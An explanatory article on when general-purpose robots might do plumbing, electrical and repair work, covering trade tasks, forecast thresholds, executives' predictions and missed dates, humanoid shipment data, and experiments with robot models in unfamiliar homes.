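# Forecasts of robots doing plumbing, electrical and repair work

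## The work, the robots and what a forecast must specify

A general-purpose robot is designed to do many different physical tasks with one body and one control system, whatever its shape. Companies are building such robots for factories, warehouses and homes, and some people expect them to take on skilled trades too, including plumbing, electrical work and general building repair. Estimates of when this will happen differ by decades, partly because people disagree about the evidence and partly because they often don't say what they are predicting. "Robots doing plumbing" can mean anything from one successful repair on film to the end of plumbing as a mostly human occupation.

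### What the trades do

Electricians install, maintain and repair a building's power, lighting, communications and control systems. They held about 821,000 jobs in the United States in 2025, according to *Electricians*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations. Most learn the trade through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 paid hours on the job each year, and most states then require a license. Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters together hold a little over half a million jobs, according to the bureau's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*.

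The largest group is general maintenance workers. The bureau's *General Maintenance and Repair Workers* counts 1.6 million of these jobs, in places like apartment blocks, hotels and factories. One person may patch a floor, replace a switch and fix a leaking faucet in the same day. Employers hire these workers for repairs too simple to need a licensed plumber or electrician, and the workers call in a specialist for harder jobs.

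Plumbers and electricians both do two kinds of work that would make very different demands on a robot. New construction means installing pipes, wiring and equipment in an unfinished building, with plans available and the walls open. Service work means finding and fixing faults in existing buildings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that new installation is often less complicated for electricians because the wiring is easier to reach. In an old house the wiring runs behind plaster, the drawings are usually gone, and previous owners may have made their own repairs. WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I. — for now*, a public-radio story, contrasts a cramped city rowhouse full of rusty pipe with a modern condo with new fixtures, both of which a plumber may see in a day.

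The split between new installation and repair matters for forecasts because official job counts combine the two. A robot that pulled cable through new office buildings could take over a good share of electricians' hours without being able to find a fault in a home's wiring.

### A leaking shut-off valve

Under most sinks, a small valve on each supply pipe shuts off the water to that faucet alone. Replacing a dripping valve is routine. Family Handyman, a US home-repair magazine, estimates that an amateur who already owns the tools can install a new one in about an hour for under $20.

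The plumber first finds where the water is coming from, since a drip from the faucet or supply tube can run down and collect on a sound valve. This Old House, a home-improvement program, lists the signs of a bad valve: corrosion or mineral buildup, water around the stem or body, a stiff handle, or failure to shut off the water completely. The plumber then checks the joint between the valve and the pipe, which determines the tools needed. On copper, a hexagonal nut near the wall indicates a compression fitting, in which the nut squeezes a metal ring (the sleeve) around the pipe. If there are no flat faces for a wrench where the copper enters, the joint is soldered and the job needs a torch. If the pipe is old galvanized steel, Family Handyman tells amateurs to stop and hire a plumber, because the threads may have corroded. The plumber has to make these checks in poor light and judge what might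 go wrong an hour later. In this example, the valve has a compression fitting on copper pipe.

Then the plumber has to shut off the water. The valve that would normally do this is the broken one, so the plumber has to find the house's main shut-off. It may be a gate valve, whose handle turns several times without rising, so the plumber can't tell by looking whether it is open. It may also be stuck. Richard Trethewey, the plumbing contractor on This Old House, warns against forcing it, because nothing else holds back full city pressure. With the main closed, the plumber turns a gas water heater down to its pilot setting, or cuts the breaker on an electric one, and opens one faucet low in the house and another higher up to drain the pipes. These steps require getting around an unfamiliar house, including its stairs, and feeling when to stop pushing, but not dexterity.

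The valve under a sink sits at the back of the cabinet, behind the drain and stored household items. A person lies on their back and reaches past these obstacles with both arms. Their hands often hide the fitting, so they have to work by touch. Natural Handyman's *How To Install A Faucet* recommends eye protection or, better, a full face shield, because dust, bits of brass, nuts and tools fall on the person underneath. A robot's cameras would be exposed to the same debris.

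The job most easily goes wrong when the plumber loosens the old fitting. The plumber holds the valve body with one wrench and turns the nut with another. Ron Hazelton's *How to replace a kitchen faucet* explains that, when tightening with only one wrench, the whole fitting can spin and twist the pipe. Loosening a corroded nut takes a lot of force, which can easily damage the thin copper behind it.

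Even the direction to turn the nut is easy to get wrong. Family Handyman tells readers to turn it clockwise to loosen it, the reverse of the usual rule, presumably because a person at the sink sees the nut from behind. Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, told WHYY that a language model can learn "right to tighten," but which way is right depends on where the worker is relative to the pipe.

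After the nut comes free, the sleeve often stays stuck to the copper. The plumber tries to twist it off with pliers, gripping lightly to avoid squashing the tube. If that fails, the plumber saws into the sleeve at an angle with short strokes, stops before the blade reaches the copper, and twists a screwdriver in the cut until the sleeve snaps. This step therefore requires strength, a fine touch and a fallback method, within a few minutes and in a space the size of a suitcase.

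Fitting the new valve takes less force. The plumber slides a new nut and sleeve onto the pipe, sets the sleeve slightly forward of any marks the old one left, and adds a very light coat of sealing compound. The plumber then tightens the nut until it is snug, which has to be judged by feel, and gives it another half to three-quarters of a turn. The joint will seep if the nut is too loose, and overtightening can damage the valve or the pipe. A company designing for robots might well choose push-fit valves, which go on without tools if enough straight, round, undamaged pipe sticks out of the wall, but removing the old valve would be no easier.

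To test the joint, the plumber closes the new valve, reopens the main, runs the faucets until the air is out, and looks and feels for water around the nut. A slow leak may take a while to show. The plumber then turns the water heater back on, mops up, collects the tools and old parts, and puts the household's things back under the sink, which requires little except care with other people's property.

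That makes seven steps, and a customer pays for all of them. The useful measure is therefore the job success rate, the share of whole jobs finished correctly without human help. If a robot got each step right 95% of the time, could not recover from mistakes, and made them independently, it would finish 0.95⁷ of its jobs, or about 70%. At 99% per step, it would finish 93%. If the 95% robot noticed and corrected half of its mistakes, it would finish about 84%. Failures also vary in severity, from a puddle left after cleanup to a pipe broken at the wall that leaves a family without water.

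### A dead outlet

Electrical faults are also difficult because the cause is often somewhere other than the symptom and the materials can kill. When an outlet stops working, the electrician first checks whether others nearby are dead too, then goes to the breaker panel. A tripped breaker sits slightly out of line with its neighbors and gives a little when pressed, according to Family Handyman's *Troubleshooting Dead Outlets and What to Do When GFCI Won’t Reset*. The electrician then checks the ground-fault outlets, which have test and reset buttons and cut the power when they detect leaking current. Electricians often connect several ordinary outlets to one of these, so a tripped ground-fault outlet in one room can cut power to an outlet in another, and the labels that should warn of this tend to fall off. Family Handyman estimates that more than half of dead outlets need nothing beyond these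 checks.

The rest require someone to work inside the wall. Electricians wire outlets in sequence, so one bad connection can cut off everything after it, and HomeTips' *Outlet has no power but breaker not tripped* lists a hidden junction box among the possible causes. The electrician switches off the power, tests everything in the box to make sure it is dead, pulls the outlet forward and tugs each wire in turn. Wires pushed into holes in the back of an outlet are a common cause, since they work loose with age. If every wire holds, the electrician moves on to the next box. Mistakes here are more dangerous than a missed leak that wets a cabinet. Someone who misjudges which wires are live may get a fatal shock, and a loose connection left in place keeps heating up inside the wall.

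Much of the reasoning in these two jobs is already available without a robot. In *Claude diagnosed my washing machine problem in minutes*, Sood (2026) described how an AI model's questions about a cryptic error code led to the real fault in a machine that had seemed beyond repair. Such help isn't reliable yet. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) tested six models on 991 questions about phones, computers and lost data, and all of them, including the best, GPT-5.4, made significant errors, some of them unsafe. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and the test did not cover pipes or house wiring. Still, the uncertainty about trade robots is now mostly about the physical work, though this overlaps with the reasoning. Tugging a wire, for example, is part of diagnosis, and a chatbot can't do it from a photograph. If householders use AI models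 to fix more of the easy faults themselves, the calls left for a tradesperson or a robot will probably be harder on average than today's.

### Robots, remote control and autonomy

A humanoid is a general-purpose robot with a torso, two arms and a head, usually on two legs. The case for using humanoids in repair work is that people designed cabinets, stairs and wrenches for human bodies. But a general-purpose robot could instead have wheels, or one long thin arm that fits behind a drain. Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Specialized machines, such as robots that only inspect sewers, are a separate category, and their success or failure is weak evidence about general-purpose robots.

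In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely, either to do the job or to record movements for training. An autonomous robot chooses and carries out its own movements. Many arrangements fall in between, such as a robot that works alone until it gets stuck and then calls for an operator. A viewer can't tell from a video which arrangement is in use, and even a robot with nobody at the controls may be following a script. The surroundings may also have been prepared, which isn't possible in a stranger's kitchen. Krishnaswamy told WHYY that when an older version of Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid, carried tools across a worksite in a promotional film, its makers knew and controlled the surroundings in advance.

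### Four thresholds

Most forecasts about robots in the trades are about one of four events:

1. Demonstration: a robot completes a real trade job at least once without human control.
2. Supervised service: robots do paid trade jobs while a person watches, helps or takes over.
3. Competitive service: robots do common trade jobs unaided, at a price and quality that match a human tradesperson.
4. Replacement of most hours: robots do more than half of the working hours in a trade.

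Demonstrating a repair of the leaking valve takes one robot, one cabinet and as many failed attempts as the company can fund. A competitive service has to match a plumber's price, and its robot must also handle the galvanized pipe and the stuck main, or at least recognize them and leave before doing damage. Replacing most of plumbers' hours would take enough of these robots to cover a country, and customers willing to let them in.

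The events do not have to happen in the order listed. A company could sell supervised repairs, with remote operators handling every difficult moment, before any robot had finished a whole job alone. Licensing might also cause the thresholds to be reached at different times. A licensed electrician could perhaps take responsibility for a robot's work, much as for an apprentice's, but many states would probably need new rules before a robot could work with no person responsible.

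A forecast that someone could later check would name its threshold, the trade, and whether it covers service work, new construction or both. It would also give a place and a degree of confidence, since "by 2040" might be a best guess or a date the forecaster is 90% sure of. Leave these out and two people can appear to quarrel while agreeing. Take two invented forecasters. A announces that robots will be doing plumbing by 2031. B replies that robots will not take over plumbing before 2050. They sound some twenty years apart. Now suppose each fills in a best guess for every threshold, for plumbing service work in the United States:

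| Threshold | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2028 | 2029 |
| Supervised service | 2031 | 2033 |
| Competitive service | 2041 | 2040 |
| Replacement of most hours | 2056 | 2052 |

A was talking about supervised service and B about most of the trade's hours. They differ by at most four years on any single threshold, and B expects the largest change sooner, despite sounding more skeptical. If A had instead forecast competitive service in 2032 and B had kept to 2040, they would have a real dispute about how quickly robots will stop needing help.

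## What robot companies predict, and how their earlier predictions turned out

In August 2026 David Reger, founder and chief executive of the German company Neura Robotics, told Bloomberg that robots would take every physical task within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. His forecast includes plumbing and electrical work. Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task* quotes him as adding, "There will be no exceptions." Reger also thinks companies already teach robots new tasks much faster than they teach people, according to 24 Канал's *Физический ИИ и роботы заменят ручной труд уже в ближайшие годы* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his remarks.

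Reger's word "take" could mean two things, and "no exceptions" fits both. If he meant that robots will take tasks over from people, he is predicting that they will replace most hours of human work in every trade by 2031. If he meant only that some robot will be able to do each task by then, he is predicting something closer to a demonstration, which could come decades before replacement.

Reger sounded more cautious in a longer interview with McKinsey, *The robotics tipping point*. He expected robots to be "a new standard" by 2040, when people would find it hard to remember cleaning their own houses, but said the industry need not wait until then to scale up. Neura is starting with factories because a humanoid there doesn't have to do everything. It can press a button, turn on a switch or put a part into a machine, and Reger thinks such abilities already cover 50 to 60 percent of workforce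 tasks worldwide. He gave no source for that figure, and those abilities cover very little of the work of replacing a shut-off valve.

Part of Reger's case is that Europe, China and Japan will lose a combined 100 million workers in five years. That shortage would explain why customers want robots, but it isn't evidence that the robots will work. His technical argument is more relevant to the trades. He thinks competitors who train VLAs on video are making a mistake, because most tasks also need touch and sometimes sound, such as the click of a part going in. Neura therefore has more than 1,000 workers at other companies wear suits that record video, touch and sound while they do their jobs. If Reger is right, much of the industry is collecting the wrong data, which makes it harder to believe that robots in general will do every physical task by 2031.

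Projected production also makes the literal forecast hard to meet. Electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, and general maintenance workers hold about 2.9 million jobs in the United States, so it would take roughly 1.5 million robots working human hours to do half their work. The market-research firm IDC expects makers to ship a little over 750,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects 50,000 for 2026. If shipments grew by a steady percentage each year between those two figures, makers would ship about 1.5 million humanoids from 2026 through 2030, and all of them would have to go to these three American occupations to meet the forecast.

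This is only a rough check. Robots could work longer days than people, and trade robots need not be humanoids. IDC's forecast is also unstable, since the company raised its number for 2030 by about half within months, from the 510,000 it expected in April (IDC 2026). But factories, warehouses and other countries will want robots too, and someone would still have to build robots that can do the work.

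### Factory work first

Elon Musk's current forecast for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, is narrower. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, he said deliveries to outside companies would start around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The robots would first do industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. Tesla has installed most of a line meant to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week, but Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate. In early December he gave the same timeframe for building a useful Optimus at scale, but did not say how many robots that meant (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

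Musk also described what doesn't work yet. Tesla still has problems with the AI's architecture, and it has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. The hand is the main hardware problem, because the fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant wear without healing as skin does. Replacing a shut-off valve takes much the same combination of strength and delicacy. Tesla is also short of training data, and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practice tasks.

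None of this concerns trade work, so Musk's date doesn't correspond to any of the four thresholds. It is better read as a lower bound on when robots will reach them, because a robot is unlikely to manage paid repairs in strangers' houses before it can last in a factory, where the owner controls the lighting, the floor and the parts.

Brett Adcock, founder of the California company Figure, makes bolder and vaguer predictions. In an interview for *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, and the robot revolution to end hard work* (Del Rey, 2024), he looked forward to "a world where any physical labor is a choice." *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We're building a new species here." Taken literally, the first statement includes the trades, but neither statement has a date by which to check it.

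Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2025 that wide use of humanoids in factories was less than five years away. Later that year he told Britain's Channel 4 News that building data centers would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters. The two statements are compatible, since the construction is happening now and the robots would start in factories. Nvidia sells chips for robots and for data centers, so it gains from both. Huang is the only executive in this section who mentioned the trades by name, and he predicted more work for people.

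### Promised and actual dates

The deadlines for some earlier targets have passed, and shipment data gives an early check on others. Musk's targets are the easiest to follow because he repeats them on earnings calls. Del Rey reports that in 2024 Musk aimed to produce robots for Tesla's own use by the end of 2025 and for other companies in 2026. Neura's goal in 2025 was to deliver five million robots by 2030, according to Porsche's *The real colleague*.

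| Target | Who set it, and when | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus possibly on sale to outside customers | Musk, April 2024 | End of 2025 | Missed; now expected around the end of 2027 |
| Optimus in production for Tesla's own use | Musk, 2024 | End of 2025 | Late; Tesla announced the first robots of production quality in October 2026 |
| Optimus in production for other companies | Musk, 2024 | 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 |
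| Several thousand Optimus robots built and doing useful things | Musk, January 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Potential to ship 100,000 Figure robots | Adcock, early 2025 | Early 2029 | Not yet due; all makers outside China shipped about 1,250 humanoids in the first half of 2026 |
| First deliveries of 1X's NEO to US homes | 1X, October 2025 | 2026 | At most about 1,250 in the first half of 2026, the same total for all makers outside China |
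| Five million Neura robots delivered | Neura, 2025 | 2030 | Not yet due; IDC expects all makers together to ship about 750,000 humanoids that year |

The number 1,250 comes from IDC's data, in which Chinese companies made 95% of nearly 25,000 humanoids. It probably excludes robots that a company builds and keeps, so it may understate how many machines Figure has. Neura's target includes robot arms and other machines as well as humanoids. Even so, Figure would have to average 25,000 robots a year to reach 100,000 in four years.

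Tesla's reporting doesn't give enough detail to check its Optimus predictions more closely. 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Tesla's third-quarter results included no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue, and that the entry for production capacity was blank.

Between April 2024 and October 2026, Musk pushed back his date for outside sales by two years. The date was about twenty months away at the start of that period and about fourteen months away at the end. If it kept slipping at that rate, the first outside deliveries would come in 2032. Two points are far too few for a real forecast, and Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024. But the dates he gave in 2024 were one to two years too early even for factory work, which is much easier than plumbing.

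Companies have done better at keeping smaller promises. Sellers (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that Figure's robots worked at a BMW car plant in South Carolina for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts before Figure retired that model. Agility Robotics, an American company, has had its robot Digit in commercial use for nearly three years. Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at one warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers calls a small volume for a large distribution center.

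Agility says Digit was about 98% accurate in moving some 25,000 bins at another customer's sites. But moving a bin is closer to one step of a repair than to a whole job. Even if every step were as easy as moving a bin, a robot with 98% accuracy per step and no way to recover from mistakes would complete about 87% of seven-step jobs.

### What executives know and what they are selling

Executives at robot companies see robots months before the public does, including the failures that never appear in promotional videos. If Reger or Adcock has watched a robot do something new and difficult in a private laboratory, his confidence is a clue to progress that no published experiment shows yet.

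The people who make these forecasts also use them to raise money. Neura has $1.4 billion from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and Bosch, according to SWP's *Neura Robotics aus Baden-Württemberg*, and Figure had already raised more than $700 million by 2024. A founder who told investors that useful robots were twenty years off would have trouble raising the next round. The forecasts also help with sales, because customers who expect a long timeline have good reason to wait. Reger told McKinsey that potential customers often want to wait until a robot has worked around the clock for a year. He replies that by then others will already have the robot, and the customer's company may no longer exist.

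Critics can have a stake as well. Brad Porter, who used to head robotics at Amazon and whose own company sells wheeled robots, told Del Rey that nobody has enough data to train humanoids to work safely in many different settings.

Readers can give more weight to statements that could hurt the speaker. Musk gains little by telling shareholders that Optimus might wear out in a month, except perhaps an excuse for the delay, so the hand and the robot's durability are probably real obstacles. Agility's 98% comes from a filing with the US securities regulator ahead of a planned stock listing, where a false statement about past performance could bring legal trouble. It is also a much more modest claim than one about every physical task.

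Missed dates are weaker evidence about the long run. A company can be three years late and still succeed, and we can't tell from Tesla's delays whether competitive plumbing robots will arrive in 2035 or 2060. But the delays are a reason to add years to any date an executive gives for a first product, and to add more for work the company hasn't tried.

### Where the humanoids went

In October 2026 Sellers, writing for human-resources managers, reported that humanoid shipments had quadrupled and that most of the machines had gone to laboratories and showrooms. The IDC data behind the report shows faster growth, with shipments in the first half of 2026 up 432% on a year earlier, or more than five times as many. About 69% of the robots went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, and government centers that collect training data.

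That share was 83.8% in 2025. Because the total grew quickly, the number of robots going elsewhere rose from about 3,000 in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in six months. This is a real change that is easy to miss when looking only at the 69%.

Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 humanoids in the same six months. It put 19% in service and guidance, 13% (about 2,900 robots) in manufacturing and 5% (about 1,100) in warehousing and logistics. Neither firm names construction or building repair among the uses. The closest thing to electrical work was an inspection task for a power facility, which a humanoid called Tien Kung 3.0 performed in a demonstration at a Beijing robot conference in August (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

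The counts differ by a factor of two. A third research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), a Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, and the industry report that Tao and Zhang described put China's shipments above 40,000. Part of the difference probably comes from what each source counts as a humanoid, since some models have wheels and others are small enough to sell as companions for children.

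Smart Analytics also disagrees with IDC about where the robots went, assigning more than 70% to industrial and commercial uses, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. That looks like the opposite of IDC's finding, but the two firms may be classifying the same robots differently. Counterpoint notes that one model from Agibot, a leading maker, is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for entertainment, and those robots could be counted under either commercial use or entertainment.

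Forecasts about American trades also depend on where robots can be sold. Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids in IDC's count. In July 2026 the US communications regulator stopped certifying new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids, on national security grounds. IDC's *FCC Robotics Ban* (2026) predicts that the rule will hurt humanoids more through 2030 than any other kind of robot IDC tracks, partly because American makers still depend on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts. If the rule stays, a cheap and capable repair robot could be in use in China for some time before American plumbing companies could buy one.

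### Cleaning by remote control

A few companies already sell humanoid robots' work in homes, with a person controlling much or all of what the robot does. Tau Robotics offers a humanoid housekeeper in San Francisco for $30 an hour. De La Cruz (2026) reports in *Present-Day Developments* that a woman who tried it thought it did a solid job, but a human operator was controlling it remotely.

1X, a Norwegian-American company, has a similar arrangement for its NEO humanoid. The company opened orders in October 2025 and offered remote help from its staff with chores the robot couldn't yet do alone. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO that month, an operator controlled it for every chore.

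Of existing services, these come closest to the second threshold, supervised service, but they do cleaning rather than trade work. They show that some customers will let a stranger remotely operate a robot with cameras in their homes. They don't show that the robot can do the work alone, and they don't save much labor while each robot needs its own operator. Tau's $30 has to cover the operator's time as well as the machine, so part of the value to the company is probably the recorded movements, which it can use for training.

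Remote control could be worth more for plumbing than for cleaning, because fewer people have the knowledge the operator needs. A licensed plumber who didn't have to drive between houses could see more customers in a day, and could take over only when a robot got stuck. But the plumber would still depend on the robot's hands. Through a headset in another city, a plumber could see the main shut-off valve, but without good force feedback couldn't feel that it had seized and that one more push would break it.

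## Experiments on robots working in homes they have not seen

An autonomous repair robot would have to work in houses and on fittings it had never seen. Researchers use the term "transfer" for a robot's success with places, objects or tasks that were not in its training data. According to *RDT2*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, most robot systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware that their training covered.

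Since 2025 a few companies have taken robots into unfamiliar homes and counted what they got done. The chores were tidying, folding and dishes, so these experiments can't show that a robot could fix a leak. But they do test a common argument that trade robots will take decades because every house is different.

### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

Developers usually start building a VLA from a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. Such a model can recognize a sink or a drawer before it has controlled a robot. *π0.5*, by Black, Brown and colleagues, describes how Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco robotics company, builds on one.

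The model also learns from demonstrations, in which people teleoperate robots through a task while the system records the camera images, joint positions, instruction and movements. Imitation training then adjusts the network to give the recorded movements a higher probability. It maximizes the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where a is the recorded movement, o is what the robot sensed, ℓ is the instruction, and π is the probability the model assigns. The last stage of π0.5's training used only successful recordings, which are good examples of how to do a task but probably contain few examples of how to recover when something goes wrong.

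A VLA outputs a short sequence of movements at a time, called an action chunk. For π0.5, a chunk lasts one second and contains 50 sets of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Each set has 18 or 19 numbers, so the model has to produce about 900 numbers that are consistent with each other.

The simplest way to do this would be to predict the average of what people did in similar situations. But a hand can reach around a drainpipe on the left or on the right, and the average of the two goes straight into the pipe. Many VLAs avoid this with flow matching, which teaches the network to turn random numbers into a plausible movement. Training takes a recorded chunk a and a chunk of random noise ω of the same size, and mixes them in a random proportion τ between 0 and 1:

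x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

When τ is 0 the mixture is pure noise, and when τ is 1 it is the recorded movement. The network f receives the mixture, along with what the robot sensed and the instruction, and has to estimate the difference between the noise and the movement. Training reduces the average squared error of that estimate:

‖(ω − a) − f(x, o, ℓ)‖²

To choose a movement, the robot starts with fresh random noise. The network estimates the direction from a good movement to the noise, and the robot shifts the noise slightly in the opposite direction. π0.5 makes this adjustment ten times, and the robot then carries out the resulting movement. Depending on the starting noise, the movement may go to the left or right of the pipe, but it should rarely go into the middle.

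One second of movement is too short to complete a chore, so most of these systems add a slower layer that chooses the next step. Given the instruction to put the dishes in the sink, π0.5 first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the plate," and then generates the movements for it. When Black and colleagues had a human expert choose the smaller instructions instead, the robot did slightly worse. For these chores, at least, choosing the next step was not the main limit on the robot's performance.

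Figure's *Helix* separates the layers further, with a slow network called System 2 that interprets the scene and the request, and a fast one called System 1 that updates the robot's movements 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer, System 0, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. In principle, this design suits repair work well, because a robot could work out slowly which nut to turn and still react quickly if the nut slipped.

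### Three new homes

To train π0.5, Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. The company then took its robots to three homes that were not in the training data and had them put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. It ran ten trials of each task, and many took two to five minutes.

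The model succeeded fairly consistently, but the scoring was generous. In the dishes task, the robot earned one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for getting it into the sink. A robot that put three dishes in the sink and never touched the fourth would score 75%, even though the job was unfinished. The researchers also excluded some canceled runs, including runs that ended because the robot broke down, which a customer would count as failures.

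Physical Intelligence's own staff ran the evaluations, but the company included videos of unsuccessful runs in its blog post about the model, *π0.5* (2025), and acknowledged there that the model often makes mistakes.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. At 104, the model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test rooms, so most of its remaining mistakes must have had causes other than the unfamiliarity of the rooms.

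Black and colleagues list some of the robot's problems. It had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. Its arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It could stray from its task and open and close the same drawer several times. It also had little memory, which limited its ability to do tasks that involve going from room to room.

All of these would matter when replacing a valve. For example, a robot that had closed the main shut-off in the basement would need to remember to open it again half an hour later.

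### Practice and new tasks

Physical Intelligence released its next model, π0.6, in November 2025. The company trained a version of it on the robot's own attempts, with people stepping in to correct mistakes. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in homes, assembling boxes and making espresso. The gains reflect reliability more than transfer, because the robot had practiced the tasks it was tested on. Training through practice may still be useful for the trades. A company can't let a robot damage customers' pipes while it learns, but it could have the robot practice on a few hundred old valves mounted on a workshop wall.

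π0.7, from 2026, goes further toward new tasks. Its training prompts describe how to do a task as well as what to do, and they include generated pictures of intermediate goals. It has carried out multi-stage tasks with kitchen appliances in unfamiliar surroundings, and has folded laundry with a robot that had no folding in its own training data. If this ability keeps improving, it will matter more for repair than the ability to work in a new room, because no company can record every combination of valve, pipe and previous owner's handiwork. As with π0.5, though, Physical Intelligence designed and scored the tests itself.

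In March 2025 Google DeepMind said its first Gemini Robotics model more than doubled the performance of other leading VLAs on its own set of tests, which varied the objects, the wording of instructions and the appearance of the scene. Version 1.5, released that September, could reason in words before moving and could use skills learned on one type of robot to control another. Much of the testing used two arms fixed at a laboratory table. The results therefore suggest that VLAs can handle new objects and requests, but provide little evidence about whether a robot could find its way around a stranger's house and get into position to work.

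### Thirty rented homes

Figure's humanoids have to walk as well as use their hands. In January 2026 the company showed a robot running Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher, a four-minute sequence of 61 actions with no human help. The robot closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. In other videos it unscrewed a bottle cap, picked a pill out of an organizer and pushed exactly 5 milliliters from a syringe. For these tasks it used palm cameras and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Later, in Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots tidied a bedroom together in under two minutes.

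These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't measure how reliably the robots work. Figure's account of Helix 02 gives neither the number of trials nor a success rate, so the dishwasher run could have been typical or the best of many. The run also didn't test whether the robot could work in a home it had not seen. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, points out that Helix 02 learned from data recorded in the places where it would work.

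The test of Helix 2.5 was much better. On September 17, Adcock (2026) announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were doing chores there "without any new training." The robots had to put away toys, fold towels and make a bed. Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand. It used the sofas, beds and tables already there, and brought toys, towels and bedding that had not appeared in its training data for the chores. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bed.

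Success meant finishing the whole job. A well-folded towel that didn't reach the basket was a failure, and so was any trial in which a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a summary from a Korean developer community, gives the counts for Helix 2.5 and for an otherwise identical model that had skipped pretraining, the broad first stage of learning:

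| Chore | Whole job | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | Two pillows and both sides of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

The pretraining used Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing physical tasks. Figure gathers the recordings through a phone app, according to its *Introducing Index*.

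The strict scoring makes the robot look worse than its individual movements were. If each toy was an independent attempt, the robot would have to succeed with roughly 94% of toys to clear about 14 of them 40% of the time. The model without pretraining, which finished one job in twenty, would have succeeded with about 81%. The gap between the two models would have looked modest under a partial-credit system like the one for π0.5, but someone paying for a finished job would get one eight times as often from the pretrained model.

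Figure ran the test itself, though 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes the evaluation as blind. That probably means the people judging a trial didn't know which model controlled the robot. The published counts include the failures. Figure also released about four hours of video, which is too short to show every trial. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in the footage. At that speed, the 87 successful towel trials alone would take about seven hours.

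### How new was the work?

Figure's robot had no new training for the homes or the objects, but Figure had already trained it to fold towels, collect toys and make beds in other places, using a separate version of the model for each chore. A repairer can't be so specialized, because the valve job alone includes clearing out a cabinet, turning a stuck handle, cutting a metal ring and mopping a floor.

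Figure also reports that no test chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data. Because Index is huge, we can't tell from this share whether the robot had seen a little folding or a great deal. 腾讯科技 reports that Index now gathers about 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or about 50,000 hours a day. At that rate, 1.9% of a single day's recordings would be more than 950 hours, over twice the chore data that Physical Intelligence collected with its mobile robots for π0.5.

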